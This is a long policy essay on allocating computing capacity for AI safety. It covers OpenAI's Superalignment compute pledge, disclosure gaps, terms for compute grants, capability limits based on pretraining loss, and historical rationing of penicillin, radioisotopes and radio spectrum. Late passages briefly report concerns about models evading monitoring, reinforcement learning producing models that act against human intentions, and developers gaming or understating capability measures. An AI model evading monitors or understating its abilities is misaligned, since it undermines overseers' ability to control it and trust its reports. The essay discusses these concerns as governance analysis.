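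### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Safety research also competes for capacity. OpenAI made the best-known attempt to reserve capacity for it in 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The promise was less definite than it sounded. It covered compute secured by July 2023, so the amount would not rise as OpenAI acquired more. "Secured" could include machines that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. In the announcement, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its main bet in basic research but expected many teams to contribute, so some of the 20% could arguably have gone to other teams. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether OpenAI meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little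 before the fourth year.

Suppose OpenAI's capacity grew 2.6-fold in the first year, the rate Epoch AI found for the world as a whole. The team's share of OpenAI's total would then have depended heavily on what the promise meant:

| Reading of the pledge | Owed in the first year, as a share of July 2023 compute | The same amount as a share of compute a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 7.7% |
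| 5% every year | 5% | 1.9% |
| 1% a year for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1% | 0.4% |

In May 2024, six unnamed people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for flex compute, and the shortage kept it from trying its more ambitious ideas. Five of the six said the problem had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. They said the team had then lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. The sixth said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

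Leike put part of this account on the record when he resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI disbanded the team, then about 25 people, ten months after announcing it. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work.

In April 2026, Tech Brew gave a more precise figure in its summary of a New Yorker investigation, reporting that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. Older chips do less work in an hour, so this share would overstate the team's capacity if OpenAI measured it in chips or hours.

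Even this figure doesn't show whether OpenAI broke its promise in the first year. If the 1% to 2% is a share of the compute secured by July 2023, the team got less than half of what the 5% reading required. If it is a share of a fleet that had grown 2.6-fold, the upper end would just about meet that reading. The refused requests and the early closure are better evidence that management didn't treat the pledge as binding. OpenAI could still have given the promised compute to other safety teams after May 2024, but it has published no accounts showing this.

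In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that at the end of 2024 it had also dissolved her team, which studied the risks of very powerful AI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she placed the end of Superalignment around the same time, but Kahn's article, written in May 2024, is probably more reliable on that date. Campbell also said that OpenAI needed a lot of compute for its commercial products but "not necessarily" for its mission. She and Leike may have had different kinds of safety work in mind, since studying policy takes far less computing than experimenting on large models.

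### What companies disclose about safety

No major AI company appears to have published the share of its compute that went to safety research in 2025 or 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies and surveyed them about their safety teams, but not about computing capacity. Of the five companies that answered, only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number for its technical safety staff. It reported "10+" for a team that worked on immediate product safety.

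Other disclosures offer little help. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on how much they reveal about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists computing resources among the main gaps in what companies disclose. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI pointed to its nonprofit foundation's promise to invest at least $1 billion within a year, partly in making society more resilient to AI, but that promise does not cover access to OpenAI's own machines.

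In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* promised stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. The company had early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system that is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes and stops a training run if they can't clear the warning in time. The 20% in the headline is the extra computing needed to monitor models, not a share of OpenAI's total capacity or a budget for safety research, so it can't be compared directly with the 2023 pledge of 20%.

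Companies also decide how much capacity outside safety testers get. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher usage limits than paying customers, but that these limits depended partly on what was technically feasible. In a shortage, a company can therefore restrict outside testing without formally refusing it.

Companies have some reason to be vague about how much compute they use for safety work, because it is hard to say what counts. A filter that blocks dangerous requests uses compute every time someone sends a message, while a study of why models deceive people may need one large experiment. Adding the two together would let a company with many users report a high figure without doing much research. Separate figures for research, monitoring during training and filters on finished products would be more informative.

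### The case for leaving the choice to companies

Companies can reallocate capacity quickly. Anthropic leased more than 220,000 GPUs about six weeks after Brown's reported visit to Musk, and raised its customers' limits the day it announced the deal. By contrast, the wartime Controlled Materials Plan took eight months to become compulsory, and Canada awards large allocations of research computing once a year.

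Companies also know more than outsiders about what is coming. Brockman told Kim that OpenAI plans its capacity around what it expects its models to be able to do 6, 12 and 18 months later, which outsiders can only guess at. OpenAI also had evidence about Astra's hacking ability before the model's release and responded with more monitoring.

OpenAI argued in February 2026 that leading AI companies are uniquely placed to do safety research that needs advanced models and a lot of compute. This is a good reason to do such research inside the companies, but it doesn't justify letting their managers alone decide how much to do. A board or regulator could set a minimum amount and let the researchers choose the experiments.

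A wide choice of suppliers also protects customers from arbitrary decisions. Meta's refusal did little lasting damage to Anthropic, which already had or soon signed large deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. But that choice also makes safety refusals less effective, because a dangerous customer turned away by a careful provider can try a less careful one.

### Commercial motives and missing duties

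The main objection is that companies gain from using compute in ways that may put others at risk. Brockman suggested at a conference that the company with the most compute will win if rival models keep improving at a similar pace, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. A manager who believes this will see computing time spent on safety research as a competitive loss. Companies have commercial reasons to avoid an obvious failure, but much of the harm from a cyberattack or an outbreak would fall on people outside the company.

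Voluntary promises may not hold under competitive pressure. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Some of the companies cited what competitors were doing.

A company also owes little to outsiders when it rations compute. Contracts give paying customers some protection, but a start-up that can't get a contract has no right to one, and people whom a project might harm have no say in whether it gets compute. Public computing programmes don't assess potential harm well either, but they publish their criteria, so critics can see what is missing and press for changes. Outsiders can't do this with Google's process for allocating compute, which Brin reportedly overrides.

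### Reasons and appeals

One remedy is to borrow from administrative law, which governs how public agencies make decisions. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that courts often know less than an agency about its subject but can still check whether it gave its real reasons and considered all the evidence. They don't have to decide whether they would have made the same choice. Congress and the public are in a similar position with respect to AI companies.

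Companies already decide how much computing each user gets, through price tiers and through "routers", software that chooses which model handles a request. Caputo uses access to compute as one example in a broader discussion of whether AI systems should help govern AI. He argues that if access becomes essential to modern life, companies or governments may need rules for distributing it, and perhaps rights that users could enforce when someone limits or withdraws their access. American agencies already have to follow fair procedures when they distribute essential benefits.

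Administrative law treats general rules differently from decisions about particular people, and the same distinction would be useful in rationing computing capacity. A peak-hour limit is a general rule, so a company could announce it in advance, explain it and invite comments without hearing from each customer. Closing one customer's account is an individual decision, so it would be more appropriate to give that customer a specific reason and an appeal to someone not involved in the first decision. In an emergency, such as an attack in progress, the company could cut off access first and hear the appeal later.

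Requiring decision-makers to explain their choices could also help inside companies. Caputo suggests that if an AI system allocates resources for testing models, it should explain its choices, and a person should approve any very large shift. The same rule could apply to human managers. If OpenAI's leaders had been required to give the board a written reason each time they refused the Superalignment team extra compute, the board would have learned of the shortage months before Leike described it in public.

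Requiring companies to explain their decisions and hear appeals has drawbacks. Detailed explanations can show a hacker how to avoid detection next time, and appeals would take up staff time even when the original decision was right. A duty to justify every refusal to a competitor would probably lead companies to hire more lawyers without increasing the supply of chips. It would make more sense to start with account closures and large cuts to safety budgets, where a mistake can do serious harm and the decisions are few enough to review.

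A harder problem is that a reviewer may have no standard for judging a private company's decisions, because the company can change its priorities whenever it likes. Congress, by contrast, has to give an agency a principle to follow, and a court can check the agency's decisions against it. OpenAI's 2023 pledge could have provided a standard if the company had stated how much compute it had secured, how much it would release each year and which teams could use it.

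## Conditions, reserves and expiry dates

A grantor can set the kind of terms that OpenAI's pledge left vague. It can restrict what the recipient does, hold some capacity back, set an end date and require reports. These terms let an agency act before it understands the harm, as long as somebody notices when a recipient breaks them.

### Limits on use

Radio regulators have a special licence for uses they do not yet understand. The FCC grants experimental licences to people who want to test new equipment or use a band in a way that the allocation table does not provide for. These licences usually last two years, or up to five if the applicant can justify it. Holders may not cause harmful interference to established services. If they do, they must stop at once and may not resume until they have satisfied the FCC that it won't happen again. The FCC can also change or cancel the licence at any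 time without a hearing.

Universities, laboratories and manufacturers can get one licence that covers many experiments. They post a notice of each experiment at least ten days ahead and name a "stop buzzer" contact who can shut off the transmitter if someone complains of interference.

An agency could copy most of this for computing time, including the short term, the lack of any right to continue and the named person with authority to stop a run. The ban on interference is harder to copy because it relies on complaints, and victims of a cyberattack rarely know whose chips were used. Those who grant computing time therefore restrict who can use it and for what.

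Checks on customers are modeled on the "know your customer" rules for banks. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud providers verify the identity of customers who rent enough chips to train an advanced model, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the government. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Such checks make it harder for a sanctioned company to hide behind a false name, but they do little to stop a respectable customer with a dangerous project or an attacker who needs too few chips to attract attention.

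Governments can also check customers of finished models. In June 2026, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet because of its hacking ability. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" for a preview period. Hashim welcomed the intervention but complained that officials had no defined standard for when a model was safe to release.

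Limiting what a model may be used for goes further. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and that outsiders cannot see whether it waits the full 14 days.

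Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define restricted work so that companies can't avoid the limits by renaming what they do. They would restrict the compute that AI companies spend on improving their models, but exempt narrowly defined safety research, narrow product development and outside access. They would also restrict doubtful cases, because wrongly exempting research that speeds up AI does more damage than wrongly restricting research that doesn't. They ignore activities that use very little compute. If the exemptions prove too hard to judge, they would drop some of them.

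This approach makes sense for slowing the development of stronger models, which takes a lot of computing. It offers less protection against misuse of a finished model, because the small jobs it ignores may be the dangerous ones. Counting doubtful work as restricted would also catch much safety research, which involves training models and would look suspicious under a strict definition.

### Capacity held back

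Transmitters leak a little power into neighbouring frequencies, and receivers pick up some signals from outside their own band. Regulators therefore leave a guard band, a strip of empty or lightly used frequencies, between services that would otherwise disturb each other. When the FCC moved television stations out of 84 megahertz of spectrum in 2017, it sold 70 to mobile phone companies. It left the other 14, one-sixth of the total, as gaps, with 3 megahertz below the phone band and 11 between the frequencies phones receive on and those they transmit on. The FCC lets wireless microphones and other low-power devices use parts of these gaps.

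A guard band prevents interference between neighbouring frequencies by staying nearly empty, but a reserve of compute is useful only if somebody can draw on it to look for harm or respond to it. An agency can run other jobs on the reserve and interrupt them when a test is urgent, much as the FCC allows wireless microphones in some guard bands.

Britain reserves capacity for government testing by giving AISI priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in the national AI Research Resource and a related supercomputing programme. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* describes how the arrangement began with AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. Priority access wastes little capacity because other researchers can use the machines when AISI doesn't need them. But it doesn't guarantee AISI a minimum amount, and the £1.5 billion is the value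 of the programme, not of AISI's share.

A reserve for safety research outside government came in October 2026, when Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million to Britain over five years. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that $50 million a year will go to testing the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and to strengthening safeguards. At the April rental rate for Blackwell chips, that would buy

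$50 million ÷ $4.08 = 12.3 million GPU-hours a year,

or about 1,400 chips running continuously. Even if each counted as three H100s, they would amount to roughly a quarter of 1% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Still, the pledge is far larger than the UK government's earlier offer to alignment researchers, which included up to £5 million of Amazon cloud credits.

A reserve stated in dollars buys fewer chips when prices rise, which may be when researchers need it most. The same $50 million would have paid for about 2,100 chips at February's price and just over 1,000 at November's median price for recent chips. Nvidia may value its donation differently, so these figures are only a guide. A reserve stated in GPU-hours would stay the same size through a shortage, but the hours would need updating as chips improve.

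The reserve also needs a definition of safety research. NVIDIA says most of the capacity will support the wider British safety and security community, and some will go to named laboratories. One of them, SOFAIR at University College London, explores new designs for open-source AI. Another, BOLD at Oxford, works on systems that learn and adapt alongside people. Their work may well make AI safer, but it could also make AI more capable, and Westover and Sheffield would probably count much of it as restricted.

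Even a large reserve can mean little without clear terms. In August 2024, after Leike's complaint, Altman reaffirmed OpenAI's pledge, describing it as at least 20% of its computing resources for safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. This version sounds bigger than the original but is harder to check, because "safety measures" could include almost any filter on a finished product.

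### Grants that end

The simplest way to correct a grant is to let it run out, as the UK's three-month awards do. With an end date, the holder must make the case for continuing the grant, instead of officials having to prepare and defend a case for stopping it. This advantage disappears if renewal becomes automatic.

Short terms also discourage investment. A company with two years left on a licence will hesitate to buy cooling equipment that pays for itself in six. Long terms encourage investment but let a holder keep a licence that another user values more. The economists Glen Weyl and Anthony Lee Zhang proposed a compromise in *Depreciating Licenses* (2022). The holder names a price for the licence, pays a percentage of it as a yearly fee, and must sell to anyone who offers that price.

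Suppose a company names a price of $50 million for its licence and the annual fee is 10% of that price. The company pays $5 million a year. A rival that can make better use of the licence can buy it for $50 million at any time, even if the company doesn't want to sell. If nobody buys it, the company keeps the licence for as long as it pays the fee.

The fee discourages the company from naming too high a price, and the risk of a forced sale discourages it from naming too low a one. Let v be what the licence is worth to the company, p the price it names, t the fee rate and q(p) the chance in a given year that somebody buys at that price. The company's expected cost for the year is

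t × p − q(p) × (p − v).

We assume that v is $50 million and that the chance of finding a buyer at that price is 10%. The other chances in the table are also invented.

| Price named | Chance of a sale | Fee | Expected gain or loss from a sale | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 25% | $3 million | $5 million loss | $8 million |
| $50 million | 10% | $5 million | None | $5 million |
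| $80 million | 2% | $8 million | $0.6 million gain | $7.4 million |

Naming the true value costs the company least here because the fee rate equals the chance of a sale at that price. With a 2% fee, the company would do better to name a higher price. If it had a 6% chance of selling at $65 million, naming that price would have an expected net cost of only $0.4 million a year, compared with $1 million for naming the true value of $50 million. A higher fee brings the price down and makes it easier for newcomers to buy, but it also reduces the reward for improving whatever the licence covers.

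For chips, the scheme mostly solves a problem that time is already solving. If $50 million worth of chips loses its value evenly over six years and the owner names the true value at the start of each year, the fees come to

10% × ($50 + $41.7 + $33.3 + $25 + $16.7 + $8.3 million) = $17.5 million.

The owner would pay more than a third of the purchase price to keep machines that are losing value. The fee would also discourage people from buying chips and manufacturers from making them. Anyone who wants computing time can rent it without forcing the owner to sell.

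The forced sale creates a worse problem because an owner who must sell to anyone at the posted price cannot turn away a dangerous buyer. An agency would therefore have to approve buyers in advance. The posted price also has the same weakness as an auction bid, because it reflects only what the owner and its rivals would earn.

Grid connections and building permits, which outlast the machines, are a better fit. An agency could also be a buyer. If it regretted granting a grid connection that the holder had priced at $50 million, it would know the cost of buying it back, and after five years it would have collected $25 million in fees towards that cost. A company that expected such a purchase could name a higher price, but every extra $10 million would add $1 million a year to its fees.

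### Penicillin and the duty to report

In March 1942, doctors in Connecticut used about half of the penicillin in the United States to treat one woman. The armed forces had first claim on what the drug companies made next, and a committee of the National Research Council decided which civilians got the little that was left. The committee's chairman, the Boston physician Chester Keefer, handled requests from doctors across the country.

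Keefer's committee treated the shortage as an experiment. Doctors had to describe the patient's infection and earlier treatment, then report the dose and the result. The committee favoured infections that it wanted to learn more about and that sulfa drugs, the standard treatment, had failed to cure. It refused patients whom penicillin seemed unlikely to help, even if they were dying. The historian David Adams describes the resulting pressure in *The Greatest Good to the Greatest Number* (1991). In August 1943 a New York newspaper helped a critically ill two-year-old girl get the drug, and the publicity brought many more pleas.

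That month, Keefer and four colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* their results from 500 patients. Penicillin worked well against staphylococcal infections, pneumonia and gonorrhoea, including cases that had resisted sulfa drugs, and it had few serious side effects. It did poorly against subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart valves that was then almost always fatal, so the committee largely stopped supplying penicillin for that disease.

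The committee that allocated penicillin had drawn the wrong conclusion about endocarditis from low doses. Leo Loewe, a doctor in Brooklyn, got penicillin directly from Pfizer and gave endocarditis patients much larger doses for longer, along with a drug to prevent blood clots. In January 1944 he and his colleagues reported seven successes in a row. The committee later reconsidered. If it had controlled every dose in the country, the mistake might have gone unnoticed for some time, because doctors would have had no new results to report from a use it had forbidden.

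The patients who were treated received a new and impure drug, though most had run out of alternatives. The endocarditis patients whom the committee turned down faced a greater risk and had no say in the decision. As production grew, the government switched to distributing the drug through hospitals in May 1944, and ordinary sales began in March 1945.

Another weakness of the 500 reports was that they described only people who got the drug. In 1947, Britain's Medical Research Council had too little streptomycin for everyone with tuberculosis, so it drew lots among 107 suitable patients. After six months, 4 of the 55 who received the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest. An agency that draws lots among equally good applications for computing time could likewise follow both winners and losers.

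That would show what computing time adds to research, but it would probably miss rare harms. If one project in 1,000 caused a disaster, an agency would have about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of seeing none in 100 grants. It would therefore learn more from reports of near misses and of dangerous abilities found in testing than from a count of disasters.

### Radioisotopes and changing limits

In August 1946, the American government began distributing radioisotopes, radioactive forms of ordinary elements, from its reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The first shipment was a tiny amount of carbon-14 for a cancer hospital in St. Louis. Biologists used radioisotopes as tracers, putting them into a plant, an animal or a person and following the radiation to see where a substance went. Doctors also used them to treat disease. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the programme in 1947.

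The historian Angela Creager describes the US programme for distributing radioactive isotopes in *Life Atomic* (2013). Applicants had to state their purpose and show that they could handle radioactive material. Research that scientists would publish got priority. A separate panel reviewed proposals to use isotopes in people, and hospitals set up local committees to supervise that use. When exports began in 1947, foreign recipients also had to send the Atomic Energy Commission progress reports every six months.

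Meanwhile, experts were lowering the limit on workers' radiation exposure. Since the 1930s, the American standard had been 0.1 roentgen a day, or about 30 a year for someone working six days a week. In the late 1940s, the national committee on radiation protection cut this to 0.3 rem a week, or about 15 a year. (For X-rays and gamma rays, a roentgen and a rem are roughly equal.) By the late 1950s, it had cut the limit to an average of 5 rem a year. A laboratory that had planned its work around the first limit had to reduce exposure by more than four-fifths within about a decade.

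Scientists learned a great deal about photosynthesis, metabolism and the thyroid gland through the programme, and publication spread the results quickly. Long-term harm took much longer to discover, because a report sent six months after a shipment cannot include a cancer that takes ten years to appear. Doctors had used radioactive phosphorus for decades to treat polycythaemia vera, a disease that produces too many red blood cells, before a randomised trial that began in 1967 showed that it caused much more leukaemia than treatment by drawing blood.

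Laboratory workers and patients bore much of this risk, some without knowing it. Reports to a grantor don't protect people whom the reports leave out. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fed radioactive iron and calcium to boys at the Fernald School, a state institution for children labelled as mentally disabled. The Commission helped pay for the work. A presidential advisory committee concluded in 1995 that the doses were low and unlikely to have harmed the boys, but that the researchers had wronged them by not telling them or their parents about the radiation.

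The Commission could correct course partly because many isotopes soon decay. Iodine-131, widely used for thyroid patients, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a hospital had to keep ordering more, and the Commission could attach new conditions or refuse. Computing time also gets used up, so developers have to keep requesting it. A trained model, however, remains usable after the computing time is spent, much as carbon-14 lasts, with a half-life of 5,700 years. An agency that wants a report on a model's abilities should therefore ask for it before training ends and before releasing the next instalment of time.

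### Limits tied to measured ability

All these terms depend on a grantor's guess about which quantity or purpose is dangerous. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* instead proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's leaders, argued that AI far beyond human understanding might escape human control even if its developers had trained it to behave well. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve.

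Their suggested yardstick, along with other tests, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier. Developers usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its loss over N tokens is

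L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e^L. A lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%. The difference looks small, but Pachocki says that OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking mathematics at around 0.76, as quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

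Loss has a clear advantage over a compute threshold because it reflects better training methods as well as more hardware. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with far less. Some of the world's strongest models therefore fall below the Californian threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for automated AI research are getting harder to measure, which also makes a single number attractive.

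In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's losses, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as programming and is rewarded for success. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

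| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also differed in capability despite nearly equal losses, scoring 130, 133 and 140. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but no upper one.

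Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. His third is that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

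The first objection is the best supported because it rests on OpenAI's own loss figures, although the ability scores come from a competitor's internal index. The other two are predictions about how companies would respond. None of the three rules out using loss as one measure among several, as OpenAI proposed. Pachocki accepts that loss misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

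Two models' losses can be compared only if both are tested on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way. Microsoft met both conditions when it tested its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's private test set, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a loss of 0.819. Anthropic used different data and units, so only the shape of its curve can be compared with OpenAI's.

Kaplan would also measure the model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would have outside auditors work inside the companies. These additions would cover more of the danger, but they would require agreement on several difficult tests, and the companies have not yet agreed on a limit for the simple one.

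OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Its first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, because OpenAI has found this harder as models improve, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models in September at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether its rivals applied similar standards. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a gentler response to crossing a threshold, in which the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that even this would do more good than harm.

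Anthropic's experience suggests that developers should not measure their own models for this purpose. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who had helped devise such promises, said at the time that they had created pressure to understate models' abilities in internal risk assessments. A limit that decides whether a company may train its next model would create the same pressure, with much more money at stake.

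## How radio allocations were revised when harm appeared

In American radio, correcting a mistaken grant has taken between thirteen months and almost seventeen years. The officials whose forecasts were wrong have seldom borne the consequences.

### Television stations placed too close together

In 1945 the FCC drew up a table that divided the very-high-frequency (VHF) television channels among the country's 140 largest markets. The agency planned to keep stations on the same channel about 150 miles apart, which seemed safe because a television signal normally fades soon after it passes the horizon. But the lower atmosphere sometimes bends these signals back towards the ground a couple of hundred miles away, and the planners had underestimated how often this would spoil reception.

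The mistake became clear in 1948, when witnesses at FCC hearings on changing the table described long-distance interference. On September 30 the FCC stopped acting on applications for new stations. TV Technology's *Fifty Years Of UHF TV* reports that this affected 420 proposed stations. The FCC explained that every new station would make the table harder to revise. A month later its chairman, Wayne Coy, wrote that the freeze would last for an "indefinite, but we hope a limited, period".

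Industry engineers worked out what a safe distance might be in the Joint Technical Advisory Committee's *Allocation Standards for VHF Television and FM Broadcasting* (1948). Their calculation for the lower VHF channels went as follows:

1. A clear picture needs a wanted signal 100 times as strong as an unwanted one on the same channel.
2. A 50-kilowatt station with a 500-foot antenna provides a strong enough signal out to 36 miles, 99% of the time.
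3. The signal from a similar station stays below a hundredth of that strength, 99% of the time, only at distances beyond 251 miles.
4. The two stations must therefore be 36 + 251 = 287 miles apart.

If viewers would accept interference 10% of the time, 212 miles between stations would be enough. With stations 150 miles apart, each would have provided 99% reliable service within a radius of only 20 miles, compared with 36 miles when stations were 250 miles apart. Each station would therefore have reliably served less than a third of the area it could serve at the wider spacing.

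The engineers called these calculations illustrative, because a specialist committee had not yet finished checking the FCC's data on how signals travel. They also pointed out that engineering could not settle how much interference viewers should tolerate, or whether more stations were better than larger service areas. An agency that sets a limit on computing faces similar choices, which it cannot settle through better measurements alone.

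Engineers also had a possible technical fix. They had locked the signals of two stations, in New York and Washington, into step, which made the interference much less visible. If this worked everywhere, the distance for 90% reliable service would fall from 212 miles to 151, almost exactly what the old plan had assumed. The committee considered the evidence speculative but urged the FCC not to adopt a plan that would rule the method out.

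In 1949 the FCC proposed a target of 220 miles between VHF stations on the same channel. It later accepted somewhat shorter distances because these stations could reduce interference by transmitting on very slightly different frequencies. The final minimum was 170 miles in the crowded north-east, 190 in most of the country and 220 near the Gulf of Mexico, where signals tend to travel farther.

The FCC set these distances without all the data it wanted. In its *Sixth Report and Order* (1952), it explained that engineers usually got large amounts of data on signals only after stations had begun regular service, so if it waited for the data before allowing stations, it might never get them. Gans makes the same point about learning through use. The FCC had itself stopped licensing in 1948 because its evidence was too poor. The hearings had improved the evidence, but the FCC eventually decided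 that it would learn little from further delay.

The freeze ended in April 1952, after more than three and a half years. Some of the delay came from a dispute over colour television, as hearings and reports on it took up most of the period from September 1949 to October 1950. In June 1951 the FCC considered lifting part of the freeze but decided against it.

The delay hurt both applicants and viewers. The New Orleans radio station WWL applied for a television licence in March 1948, was still waiting when the freeze ended, and didn't start television broadcasts until 1957. Denver and Portland, Oregon, had no television station until 1952.

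### How the pause helped existing stations

Stations that already had permission to operate could continue despite the freeze. Kittross (1979), in *Television Frequency Allocation Policy in the United States*, counts 51 commercial stations on the air at the start of 1949. Others with permits finished building, and 108 stations were operating by the end of the freeze. No new competitor could enter their markets during the freeze. From July 1951, the FCC also let these stations apply for temporary increases in power.

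By 1952 the public had bought more than 17 million television sets, which could receive only very high frequency (VHF) channels. There were 12 of these, so the new plan added 70 ultra-high frequency (UHF) channels. It provided 2,053 assignments in more than 1,200 communities and mixed VHF and UHF in many cities. The 108 existing stations stayed in the VHF band, while most new stations had to persuade viewers to buy an adapter and often a new antenna.

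CBS and DuMont, two of the four television networks, had warned the FCC against mixing VHF and UHF stations in the same cities. DuMont submitted a national plan that kept them in separate cities nearly everywhere. The FCC rejected the plan. The agency's first priority was to provide at least one television service in every part of the country, and it wanted to spread VHF channels as widely as possible because their signals travelled farther. It expected demand for UHF to lead manufacturers to build better and cheaper sets.

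*The Darkened Channels*, a 1962 note in the Harvard Law Review, describes how viewers had little reason to buy UHF sets because the popular network programmes were on VHF, while the networks avoided UHF stations because few viewers could receive them. By May 1954, 127 UHF stations were on the air, but five had closed and prospective owners had lost 54 construction permits. DuMont's network closed in 1956. In 1962 Congress gave the FCC power to require that new sets receive every channel, but in 1979 broadcasters were still using only 31% of the UHF assignments, compared with 87% of the VHF ones.

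Robert Jones, a commissioner who had dissented in 1952, told the Harvard journal that the plan had given existing stations "a tremendous windfall". He believed the FCC had chosen its distances and power limits to disturb those stations as little as possible. He admitted that he was partly speculating about motives, but it is hard to dispute that existing stations benefited.

Part of that advantage would have existed without a freeze, since the early stations had arrived first. But the freeze increased it, because for three and a half years millions of households bought equipment that worked only with those stations' channels. The FCC had stopped adding transmitters, but it did not control the number of receivers, which kept growing. By 1979 Kittross estimated that the public owned $30 billion of television sets. He thought no agency that depended on Congress for its budget would lightly make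 them useless.

### The disputed forecast that moved FM radio

Three years before the television freeze, the FCC made hundreds of thousands of radio sets useless to prevent interference that had not yet happened. The sets received FM radio, which the engineer Edwin Armstrong had developed and which gave clearer sound than the older AM system. Commercial FM broadcasts began in 1941 on frequencies between 42 and 50 megahertz. By 1945 about 50 stations were on the air and listeners owned roughly 400,000 sets.

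Kenneth Norton, an engineer who advised the FCC, thought this band was a mistake. When the sun is very active, a high layer of the atmosphere can reflect signals that would otherwise escape into space, so a distant station may drown out a local one. Norton predicted that this would seriously interfere with FM at the next peak of solar activity, in the late 1940s. Armstrong and many industry engineers replied that he had greatly exaggerated the problem.

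In June 1945 the FCC ordered FM to move to a band around 100 megahertz, which soon became today's 88 to 108. Stations could use both bands during the changeover, and the last of the old transmissions ended in January 1949, so the move took about as long as the television freeze. Owners of old sets had to buy a converter or a new receiver, and stations had to replace their transmitters, all without government compensation.

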